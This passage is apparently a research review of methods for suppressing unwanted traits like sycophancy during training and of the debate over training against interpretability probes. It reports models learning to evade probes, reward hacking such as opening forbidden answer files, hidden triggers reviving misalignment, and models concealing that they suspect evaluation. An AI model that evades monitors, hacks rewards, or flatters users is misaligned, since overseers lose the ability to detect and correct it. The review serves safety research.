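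Because stronger elicitation usually predicted better protection, Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing a prompt by measuring how strongly each candidate elicits the trait before training. In the sycophancy setting, this measure was better at ruling prompts out than at picking the best one, since every prompt that elicited no extra sycophancy failed to protect, but three that elicited a lot of it also failed. Preliminary runs on the coding and forum data also suggested that protection weakens with more training steps, perhaps because training overrides the model's initial understanding of the prompt.

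### Traits that survive behind a trigger

Anyone who uses the finished model can write prompts like those in its training data. If the model has learned to show a trait only in response to such prompts, ordinary tests will miss it. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against misalignment from insecure code, but found that the system prompt "You write secure code" brought the misalignment back, even though its literal meaning is benign and they had never used it in training.

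*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found hidden misalignment of this kind after inoculation, dilution of bad data with good data, and further training on good data. When a trigger was present, the models showed the same broad misalignment as models trained without mitigation. The problem is therefore not limited to methods that add the unwanted trait during training.

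Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied what makes a prompt trigger misaligned answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of harmful advice with the malicious-assistant prompt. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the training prompt. The training prompt asks for malice, so the higher rate is not alarming by itself, but less direct prompts, such as one about unusual tips, also raised the rate.

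They then recorded the activation just before each reply and compared it with the average over the inoculated training examples. Prompts whose activations were closer to this average brought back more misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a larger one. Similarity between the prompts' text correlated less strongly, at 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment with capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for activation similarity and slightly negative for text similarity.

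If similar activations revive the trait, preventative steering may have triggers too. A prompt might move the activations in the same direction as the steering vector. This is speculative, because Kwon and colleagues studied only prompts and did not alter the activations to test for cause and effect.

One remedy is to show the model how to behave without the training prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) assume that 5 per cent of the examples show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They pair these clean examples with varied ordinary prompts, repeat them until they fill a quarter of the training run, and inoculate the rest. They tested six combinations of model and trait, including sycophancy in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. In all six, the unwanted trait appeared less under unrelated prompts than after standard inoculation, and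 on average the models kept more of the wanted trait.

A control run repeated the clean examples equally often but also inoculated them. It did worse, so the extra clean data explain only part of the gain. The method depends on identifying clean examples correctly. Leakage rose substantially when the clean set included unwanted replies, while inoculating clean replies by mistake did little harm.

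### Supplying the trait with an adapter

Riché and colleagues use a LoRA adapter in place of a prompt or vector. They train one adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns the task. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

An adapter can supply a trait that no prompt elicits. In one test, Llama-3.1-70B was trained on 50,000 French answers written in a letter-shifting cipher, with the aim of teaching it French but not the cipher. The inoculation prompt failed because the model couldn't use the cipher on request. With the adapter attached, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it had never seen an unencoded French word in training. In another test, a 27-billion-parameter base Gemma model was trained on sycophantic replies written in capitals. Only the adapter methods suppressed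 the sycophancy, and only partially, while preventative steering and prompts failed.

Averaged over nine set-ups, the plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more than prompts or preventative steering did, but it also reduced the wanted trait more. Riché and colleagues recovered much of that loss with trainable gates, which weaken the frozen adapter on data where it isn't needed. The gated versions let some of the unwanted trait return under unusual prompts, whereas the plain adapter created no new triggers in the three set-ups they checked. The confidence intervals on the averages are wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

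A related approach lets the model learn the unwanted behaviour, but in a part that the developer can delete. A small independent experiment tried this with Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode loophole. It split an adapter into two halves and initialised them using the average difference in activations between hacking and clean solutions, with opposite signs. The half that initially pointed towards hacking was meant to learn it. After 30 steps of reinforcement learning, the full model hacked in 52.9 per cent of tests. Deleting the hacking half lowered this to 19.5 per cent.

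The control makes that figure less impressive. With the signs reversed, the model that remained after deletion hacked in 22 per cent of tests and solved 15 per cent of problems, compared with 17.2 per cent. The evaluations used only 32 problems, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Much of the reduction may come from deleting half of what the adapter learned, regardless of the direction used to initialise it.

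In an earlier version of the experiment, sorting the training updates between the halves with a vector seemed to remove hacking completely, but a vector contrasting vampires with werewolves worked just as well. The example hacks in that version came from another source, so almost any meaningful direction could separate them from the model's own solutions.

### Evidence for absorption itself

A trait score may be lower after training because the vector, prompt or adapter absorbed the pressure to learn the trait, or because the model learned to show the trait only when the training prompt is present. Riché and Warncke give the second explanation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026). Any fixed prompt that appears only in training can have this effect, even if it has nothing to do with the trait. The weights have then learned the trait, but it disappears when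 the developer drops the prompt. Wanted traits can fade for the same reason. Varying the wording of the prompt during training reduces the effect.

Absorption implies that the content of the prompt matters, and several controls show that it does. Tan and colleagues' placebo closely resembled an effective prompt but left out the statement that the code contains errors, and it gave no protection. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, unrelated instructions also did much worse than relevant ones. When Riché and colleagues replaced their adapter with a random one of the same overall size, the model learned the unwanted trait about as well as with no adapter. However, an adapter for the wrong trait gave some protection in several set-ups, which suggests that conditionalisation accounts for part of the effect.

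Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to associate meaningless prompts with behaviours. It learned to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish replies in capitals. The Bob prompt limited the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did, so this effect came from what the model associated with the name. The Alice prompt limited the learning of capitals only weakly, and Tan and colleagues don't know why.

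Other evidence fits both explanations. Riché and colleagues found that their adapters lowered the initial training loss in most set-ups, as absorption requires, but anything that helps predict the replies would lower it. When Tan and colleagues inoculated against Spanish, the probability of Spanish replies soon levelled off while the probability of replies in capitals kept rising. But they measured both under a neutral prompt, so the curves would look the same if the model had learned to reply in Spanish only under the training prompt.

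A more discriminating test measures how much training changes the trait with the prompt present and with it absent. The ratio of the two changes is k in Wichers and colleagues' formula, and their estimates close to 1 are what absorption predicts. On emergent misalignment, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection remains even when the prompt is present at test time, whereas the trait should return in full if it had only become conditional on the prompt.

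A member of Wichers and colleagues' project has since given a similar explanation. The original theory was that the prompt makes the rewarded behaviour count as following instructions. The member now thinks the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a reward-hacking persona.

There is less evidence for preventative steering. In the results on self-generated data, the weights compensate for the vector, and Grant and colleagues found that stronger vectors leave less of the trait. But neither Chen and Arditi's follow-up nor Tang and colleagues' audit included a random vector of the same length, which would show how much any constant disturbance interferes with learning.

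The test with and without the prompt would also work for a vector. Suppose that the starting model scores 10 for sycophancy, or 60 with the vector added, and that the training replies score 90. After training, the model should score about 90 with the vector, a rise of 30. Under absorption, the score without the vector should rise by the same amount, to about 40. If the model has made its new sycophancy conditional on the vector, the score without it should stay near 10. In this example, the model that had learned a hidden trigger would look less sycophantic on an ordinary test without the vector.

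## Whether sycophancy runs through one internal route or several

Adding a sycophancy vector to a model's activations can make the model far more sycophantic, and subtracting one can make it less so. These results don't establish that sycophancy is shallow, or that suppressing this direction during training would fix it. Suppression would work only if the behaviour depended on the direction and training had no reason to rebuild the behaviour, and steering tests neither condition.

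Suppose a model flatters whenever a + b is greater than 1, where a is the activation along the known direction and b is the contribution of everything else. On a prompt where a = 0.2 and b = 1.2, steering by subtracting 1 from a lowers the total to 0.4 and stops the flattery. But the direction supplied only a seventh of the original total, and setting a to zero would leave 1.2, so the model would still flatter. Steering shows that a push along the direction is enough to change the behaviour. Removing the direction's contribution tests whether the behaviour depends on it, but only for the current weights. Neither experiment changes the labels or the reward, which create the incentive to flatter.

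### A vector that steers sycophancy but fails as a penalty

A second Stanford student project, separate from the Countdown experiment, is an example of this gap. The student extracted a persona vector for sycophancy from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by contrasting system prompts that encourage sycophancy with ones that discourage it. Adding twice the vector at layer 20 raised a judge's sycophancy score for the model's replies from 4 to 90 out of 100, and the replies stayed coherent.

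The student then trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps on multiple-choice questions in which the user always says they believe a wrong answer. One reward counted only correct answers. Another also subtracted a judge's score for how much the reasoning deferred to the user. A third subtracted both that score and the projection, which measures how far the reply's average activation points along the persona vector. The table shows changes from the starting model on 200 held-out prompts.

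| Reward | Deference score (0–100) | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | −3.0 | −0.06 |
| With judge penalty (two seeds) | −4.4 and −7.5 | +0.29 and +0.22 |
| With judge and projection penalties | −1.7 | −2.76 |

With only the judge penalty, the deference score fell while the projection for the same replies rose slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The rise was nearly the same when the starting model processed the replies, so it came from the text and not from changes in the model's processing.

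Once the reward included the projection, the projection fell by more than one standard deviation, but the change in deference was too small to distinguish from zero. The deference score still had room to fall, since the judge penalty alone had lowered it further. About a quarter of the drop in projection came from changes to the weights, which made the model's activations point less along the vector even on identical text. The reward used the starting model to compute the projection, so this part of the drop could not have increased the reward. It looks like a side effect, similar to the drift in Wong and colleagues' coding runs, although the student suggests that the model changed its processing to help satisfy the penalty.

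The study covers one model, one trait and one task, with a single run for the combined reward. A change of one standard deviation in the projection changed the reward as much as moving the judge's score from 0 to 100, so the projection dominated training. The student didn't try other weightings, and a better-balanced penalty might have worked.

### Several directions that reduce agreement

Steering vectors built without sycophancy data can still reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took vectors for general roles from an existing library. Each vector represents the difference between the model playing a role and acting as its default assistant. They compared these with a targeted vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They steered one middle layer of each model and chose the steering strength using a separate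 set of questions.

The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. The sycophancy logit is the log probability of the answer that matches the user's opinion minus that of the other answer. The table shows how steering changed this logit and, in percentage points, the rate of sycophantic answers.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B: logit | Gemma 2 27B: rate | Qwen 3 32B: logit | Qwen 3 32B: rate |
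|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

The three role vectors' average logit reduction was 68 per cent of the targeted vector's on Gemma and 98 per cent on Qwen. When measured by the reduction in the rate of sycophantic answers, the Qwen figure was only 62 per cent.

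Random vectors barely changed the logit on Gemma, and the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen, the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond it, and the targeted vector did no better when compared with random vectors of the same strength. Part of the effect on Qwen may therefore be what any large disturbance would produce. The role names also didn't reliably indicate which way a vector would push the model. A Scientist vector, for example, reduced sycophancy when added on Gemma but when subtracted on Qwen.

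The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted one, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. This could mean that sycophancy runs through several routes, or equally that different vectors act on the same route. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first component of the activations. The vectors (0.30, 0.95, 0) and (0.30, −0.09, 0.95) are almost exactly perpendicular, yet each adds 0.30 to that component, so they have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same ambiguity in two real models, where many geometrically distinct vectors produced equivalent behaviour. Kelkar and colleagues also caution that low similarity doesn't establish separate mechanisms.

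A researcher could test this by adding a role vector while holding the targeted direction at its unsteered value in every later layer. If sycophancy still fell, the role vector must be working at least partly through something other than that direction.

### Kinds of sycophancy inside the model

Experiments that change one kind of sycophancy and measure the others give better evidence for separate routes. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that models can agree without praising and praise without agreeing. The strongest internal evidence for this separation still comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues. In Qwen3-30B, steering sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the most affected other behaviour moved by 1.0. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise moved it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. Steering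 in the Qwen model remained selective after Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the directions for the other behaviours.

They also explain why a single "sycophancy" vector can work despite this separation. A vector computed as a difference of averages over mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each kind of sycophancy, so it can change several kinds at once. The success of a broad vector is therefore poor evidence that the kinds share one mechanism.

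Broad vectors can also affect behaviour that a developer wants to keep. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) built a vector from the difference between disagreement and agreement at layer 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tested it on opposite claims about each topic. The vector reduced agreement by 89 per cent on topics where the model would endorse either side, but it also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 per cent. Even at a lower strength, it reduced agreement with correct statements from 100 to 70 per cent when the prompt didn't ask the model to act as a friend.

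Buchan found that sycophantic and genuine agreement occupied largely different subspaces, but the vector projected about equally onto both. The choice of layer may partly explain this, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for the two were almost identical in early layers (cosine about 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 of their main model (0.07). The examples used to build the vector also matter, because Buchan contrasted agreement with disagreement rather than sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement. Penalising such a vector during training would penalise agreement in general.

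Whether two kinds of sycophancy share a direction can also depend on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared sycophancy on facts with sycophancy on opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each steered both kinds about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11, and the AUROC of a probe trained on facts fell from 0.91 to 0.61 when it was tested on opinions.

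On Llama, steering with two separate vectors reduced sycophancy on opinions to 7 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for one combined vector. Some of this gain may come from searching over two steering strengths instead of one. Still, a penalty on the factual direction might reduce both factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma but leave opinion sycophancy largely unaffected in Llama.

### The case for a bottleneck

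The best evidence for a bottleneck concerns one narrow kind of sycophancy, agreeing with a factual error. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked attention heads by how much their behaviour differs when a user is right or wrong, then ranked them again using isolated true and false statements. Across twelve models, 40 to 87 per cent of the top heads were the same for both tasks. Switching off the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70 per cent, so resisting a mistaken user evidently depends on a few heads in this model.

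But these heads are a bottleneck for resisting sycophancy, not for producing it. They carry a signal that the user is wrong, and the model becomes more sycophantic without them. Training that rewards agreement could leave the signal intact and stop later parts of the network from using it.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) doubled the activity of ten neurons in Qwen3-4B, and the model then corrected 72 per cent of false premises in 50 held-out prompts, up from 44 per cent. This is again evidence that changing a small set of neurons is sufficient to reduce sycophancy.

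O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, fine-tuned only about 3 per cent of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B. Sycophantic choices fell from 91 to 50 per cent on questions about language processing and from 90 to 50 per cent on philosophical questions. On political questions they rose from 50 to 80 per cent, although the paper's text describes a fall. Random choice between two answers would also give 50 per cent, so the model may have become less sensitive to the questions rather than more candid. The comparisons don't include a random set of neurons, which would show whether the choice of neurons mattered.

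### The case for distributed sources

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tested both sufficiency and necessity. They used system prompts to give Gemma-2-9B three personas, one that agrees out of warmth, one that agrees to win approval and one that agrees to avoid conflict, and ran each on 948 situations. Adding eight directions to a neutral run recovered 98 per cent of the behavioural shift for the approval-seeking persona, 86 per cent for the warm persona and 40 per cent for the conflict-avoiding persona.

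They then removed the directions while the persona prompt was present, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed:

necessity = (change from removing the directions − change from removing random ones) / (change from zeroing the layer − change from removing random ones)

The result was below 0.07 for every persona. This resembles the example with a and b, where a strong push controls the behaviour but removing the direction does little. However, the experiment removed the directions only at the last token of one layer, so later layers could still get information from the persona prompt through attention. The score is also relative to zeroing a whole layer, which is so drastic that a noticeable change could still score below 0.07. The experiment supports redundancy but doesn't measure it well.

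Nor does it show three fully separate routes. The personas shared a dominant direction and relied on largely the same attention heads.

Redundancy may increase with model size. In 70-billion-parameter models, Pandey found that restoring the shared heads' normal activity could still correct the behaviour, but removing the heads no longer had the clear effect it had in smaller models. A bottleneck found in a small model therefore may not exist in a larger one.

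Pandey also found that training can change sycophancy a great deal without changing this circuit much. When DPO turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr-7B, sycophancy rose 3.6-fold, but the heads' importance for sycophancy remained just as closely correlated with their importance for judging facts. Sycophancy fell from 39 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5 per cent in its retrained successor, Llama-3.3-70B, but most of the shared heads remained. Removing the direction that signals a user's error raised the newer model's sycophancy by 27 points, recovering much of the old tendency. Keeping these heads unchanged would probably not have prevented the increase in Zephyr, because training seems to have changed how the model uses their signal.

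Sycophancy can also come from traits that developers want. *The Geometry of Yes*, a forum post, describes research in which vectors for positive emotions such as "loving" and "calm" affected sycophancy, and suppressing them made the model harsher. It also cites a finding that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic. If so, preference data that reward warmth could strengthen sycophancy even after a developer removes every label that favours false agreement.

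### What the training results would imply

Suppose a developer blocks one sycophancy direction while the data still reward sycophancy. If the behaviour stays low throughout long training, the direction may be a bottleneck, but an anchor or limited exploration could produce the same result. The developer would also have to test for other kinds of sycophancy, which might have grown.

If sycophancy returns after a delay, training has found or built another route, or the direction no longer represents what it did. We can't tell from the return alone whether the other route existed beforehand. It would help to steer the starting model along the directions found after the return, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did for misalignment. If this produced sycophancy, it would show only that those directions could already produce the behaviour. A fast return would suggest that strong alternatives were available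 from the start.

Absorption is weaker evidence about the number of routes. Like the constant in the two-weight model, a vector could absorb sycophancy that has many internal sources, provided it makes the training replies more probable. If the vector supplies only praise, training can still teach agreement, as happened with Wichers and colleagues' praise prompts. Tang and colleagues' vectors may have left so much of the trait partly because they didn't supply every kind of sycophancy, though steering at only one layer is another possible reason.

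A researcher could test this directly by training models on data that reward both praise and agreement, with the praise direction blocked in one group and supplied in another, and measuring both behaviours throughout. If agreement grew faster with praise blocked than in ordinary training, the pressure would have moved from one kind of sycophancy to the other. If agreement grew at the usual rate in both groups, the models would be learning the two kinds largely independently.

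## The argument over training on a model's internals

Testing whether sycophancy has moved to another route requires interpretability tools that still work on the trained model. Some safety researchers oppose training on activations because they expect it to stop those tools from working. Both sides have argued mostly in essays and forum threads. Reasoning alone is enough to identify a risk and its consequences, but finding out how often it occurs requires experiments.

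### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included the objection in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In MIRI's version of the list, he argues that a developer who optimises against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". He doesn't say how large each part is, and the balance varied widely in the experiments. Models trained against frozen probes mostly evaded them, while models trained against updated probes mostly changed their behaviour.

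According to another item on the list, an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to mislead people, so people can't tell from its behaviour whether it is misleading them. This is why losing the detector would matter so much.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz nicknamed training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique" in March 2025. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his rule. When a model produces an output X by some method M, and an interpretability technique T reveals something about M, Mowshowitz would let developers train on X but never on M or T, because they use T to find out that a model is misbehaving. On this view, training on T has a drawback even if it improves behaviour, because the developer can no longer use T to confirm the improvement.

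Critics often compare interpretability to a held-out test set, the examples researchers keep out of training to measure what a model has really learned. A hypothetical example shows when it is better to keep a detector out of training too. Suppose half of a developer's training runs would produce a deceptive model, and the detector catches nine in ten of these without false alarms. If the developer discards every model the detector flags, 9 per cent of the remaining models are deceptive. The developer could instead train against the detector until every model passes, which would make some of the deceptive models honest and teach the others to hide their deception. This leaves a smaller share of deceptive models only if it makes more than 82 per cent of them honest.

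If nine runs in ten would produce a deceptive model, the threshold falls to 47 per cent, because screening has few honest models to choose from. In Wong and colleagues' harder coding task, every unmonitored run learned to hack, so a developer who only tested finished models would have had none to keep. Yudkowsky's list includes the related point that knowing a system is planning harm doesn't tell anyone how to build one that isn't. But a developer who trains against the only detector can't find out how many models became honest, since they all pass it.

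### Nanda's case for research

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, replied to the critics in February 2026 in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda argues that some goals may be much easier to specify through a model's internals than through its behaviour, such as whether the model acted for the right reasons, or whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. He defends the research but takes no position on whether companies should use the results in their largest models.

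A commenter replied that the order of the checks matters. A developer who trains on behaviour can still look further upstream, at the model's written reasoning and then at its activations. If the developer trains on the activations as well and the bad behaviour disappears, the activations may have become obfuscated, and the developer has nothing further upstream to check.

Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques. If training defeats linear probes, nonlinear ones may still work, and a probe for one concept may survive training against another. In Fel and colleagues' small network, a nonlinear probe recovered nearly everything that a linear one had lost, which supports this argument. However, fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour. A developer who wrongly believes that a model has stopped deceiving people has no new examples, and may have to rely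 on old ones that no longer resemble what the model does.

Nanda also suggests that training a model to write code without needless error handling seems fairly harmless, whereas training against reward hacking might damage the ability to detect deception in general. Training against sycophancy could fall into either category. Praise is largely a matter of style, but Pandey found that many of the attention heads involved in agreeing with a user's mistake also help the model judge facts. Penalising such agreement might therefore disturb a signal that a lie detector depends on.

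### Whether refitting the probe makes things worse

Nanda worries more about methods that keep refitting the probe than about frozen probes. Training against one frozen probe puts pressure on one direction, and the developer can probably fit another probe afterwards, whereas repeated refitting puts pressure on what Nanda calls "the property of being probeable". A commenter objected that if the model first responded by moving the information to another linear direction, it may well do so again, and refitting would keep working.

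A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed passing gradients through the fitting of the probe. The gradient would then account for how the probe's boundary moves with the activations, so it wouldn't favour a uniform shift in them. The model could still evade the probe by storing the information nonlinearly, though the commenter thought this less likely.

The experiments so far don't support Nanda's worry, since fresh probes could still read models trained against updated probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* accepts that the frozen-probe results illustrate Mowshowitz's concern, but concludes that training on internals need not undermine later auditing. But those runs were short and the models were small, so stronger optimisation could still prove Nanda right.

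Commenters also disagreed about reinforcement learning, where no gradient passes through the probe. One expected it to be worse because it would teach the model to evade many probes, while back-propagation would defeat only one particular probe. Wong and colleagues found evasion without gradients through the probe, but the drift was concentrated around the monitored layer, which doesn't look like evasion of probes in general. The same commenter noted that a reward model with a linear output is itself a probe on the last layer, and that developers have long trained against these without obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model is usually a separate network that stays fixed while the language model trains. In that respect it is more like the frozen reward probes of Goodfire, the interpretability company behind Prasad and colleagues' experiments, than a probe on the model being trained.

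### Who has to show that the method is safe

One critic worried about what AI companies would do with a method that worked, arguing that they adopt anything useful until someone proves that it causes obfuscation. The critic thought this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. The critic's main example was training on written reasoning. Anthropic did this at first, and OpenAI had to devote a whole paper to showing that it teaches models to hide their intentions.

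Nanda thought outside researchers could easily show obfuscation if it occurred, and also wanted evidence that the damaged tool had been useful. The first point has held up on small open models, where Wong and colleagues found drift within months. But outsiders usually can't read the activations of the largest proprietary models, so they would have to extrapolate.

Nanda also doubted that companies would adopt these methods soon, because changing their training systems would be so much work. A commenter estimated that it would take a few days, and Nanda conceded that adding a probe's score to the reward would be easier than differentiating through the probe. Commercial interest has continued to grow. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that Goodfire raised money in February at a valuation of $1.25 billion and presented new results from probe penalties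 in November. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. After ordinary training, the models opened the file almost every time, but a probe penalty on reward hacking reduced this to near zero. When the models then trained on chess problems, the one trained without the earlier penalty looked at the answers 99 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for the penalised model.

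The penalty could also change the internal pattern that the probe detects, as critics had predicted. Thomas Fel, a co-author, told Booth that recalibrating the probe could make the pattern detectable again, and that more sophisticated tools could help where this failed. The models were about a three-hundredth of the size of the largest systems. Goodfire has an obvious interest in the method, but its chief scientist still lists loss of monitorability as a possible obstacle.

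### What there is to lose

In February, Nanda questioned the value of a held-out test based on interpretability. He had seen no lie detector that seemed trustworthy, and little important use of internals beyond probes that detect misuse. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes such probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and notes that neither company's work addresses evasion learned through reinforcement learning.

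Developers now have more to lose if training on a model's internals makes them harder to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

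Written reasoning, the main alternative, is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK government's AI Security Institute also warns, in its *Technical primer* (2026), that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text, though Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

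Even an imperfect monitor of this kind is valuable, because it covers cases where the text shows no sign of a problem. Developers would also be slowest to notice in those cases that the monitor had stopped working. Refitting probes can't show whether training against a probe would damage these newer tools, which read far more than one direction.

### Conditions under which it might work

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like approaches to AI, thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right about language models. He thinks training on a language model's internals would be safe only if interpretability became thorough enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. He defends a different design, modelled on compassion. People can feel distress merely because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so he argues that the brain's reward system must respond to activity inside a learned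 model of the world. Byrnes argues that this doesn't destroy the signal because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors update the beliefs, while rewards update only the desires, so rewards create no gradient that would distort the beliefs the reward system reads.

In a later footnote, Byrnes concedes that this design can still fail, because the reward will reinforce a deceptive plan that arises by chance and doesn't trigger the detector. Cundy and Gleave's models failed similarly. A commenter suggested copying the design in language models by using rewards from interpretability to update only the parameters responsible for desires, but acknowledged that such parameters may not exist.

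Other defenders compare how well the features a detector reads and the misbehaviour itself would hold up under training. If the model needs those features for useful work and the misbehaviour is incidental, training should remove the misbehaviour first. A linear probe would be a poor choice against a model that resists shutdown because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. The incentive to resist would be strong, and the model could probably change how it represents the plan without losing much ability. This argument fits the experiments fairly well but is hard to apply in advance. Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probe and Libon and colleagues' harmfulness probes looked similar before training, and much of the difference in results came from refitting and from what the task rewarded.

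In July 2026, a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued on more practical grounds that the technique isn't always forbidden. Developers may train on any proxy, the contributor wrote, as long as they keep other measures for validation that don't share the proxy's blind spots or degrade along with it. The contributor also stressed that it matters whether an acceptable way to earn the reward is easy to find, and cited an experiment in which Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful replies that evaded a probe, so that no honest strategy could earn full reward. About 30 per cent of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so that part came from changed activations.

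The same post describes an experiment in which Taufeeque and colleagues trained models, with no probe penalty, on a programming task where copying the expected answer into the code earned the most reward. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models also became more likely to describe such copying as acceptable, so they may no longer have represented it as deceptive. A new probe fitted to the task still detected the copying perfectly. Keeping a detector out of training removes the incentive to evade it, but training can still make it less accurate, so developers need to recheck it after any substantial training.

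### Whether the objection covers preventative steering

Nanda's definition of training on internals includes adding a steering vector, as preventative steering does. Mowshowitz's wording, read literally, forbids this, since finding the vector takes an interpretability technique. But Yudkowsky's argument depends on a detector's score, and preventative steering has none, so training doesn't reward a model for hiding flattery from the vector. The argument applies to feature constraints such as BLOCK-EM, which penalise a reading of the activations, but not to inoculation prompts, which don't use the activations.

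A developer who later monitors the model with the same vector could still miss the flattery. In the earlier two-component example, flattering replies averaged 3 on the first component, plain replies averaged 1, and the probe's boundary was at 2. Suppose steering adds 2 to that component during training, and training changes the weights to subtract 1.5 in compensation. Once the developer removes the vector, flattering replies average 1.5 and plain ones −0.5, so the probe misses the typical flattering reply. Nothing in the loss rewarded evading the probe, and moving the boundary would fix the problem, but a developer who kept the old boundary would think the flattery had gone.

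Steering might also weaken the vector's control over behaviour, and moving a boundary wouldn't repair that. Bhalla and colleagues saw this when they steered towards refusal on data that taught the opposite. Preventative steering differs because the vector and the data agree, but they could conflict if the developer adds too much of the vector.

A developer can also reintroduce selection when choosing which model to keep. If they try several steering strengths and keep the model with the lowest reading along the vector, they are using that reading as a score. Choosing among five models applies far less pressure than thousands of gradient updates, but the developer can easily avoid it by judging the models by their replies instead. They can then compare the starting and trained models on identical text, using both the steering vector and a separately fitted probe. If only the vector's readings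 have shifted, they can switch to the probe for monitoring.
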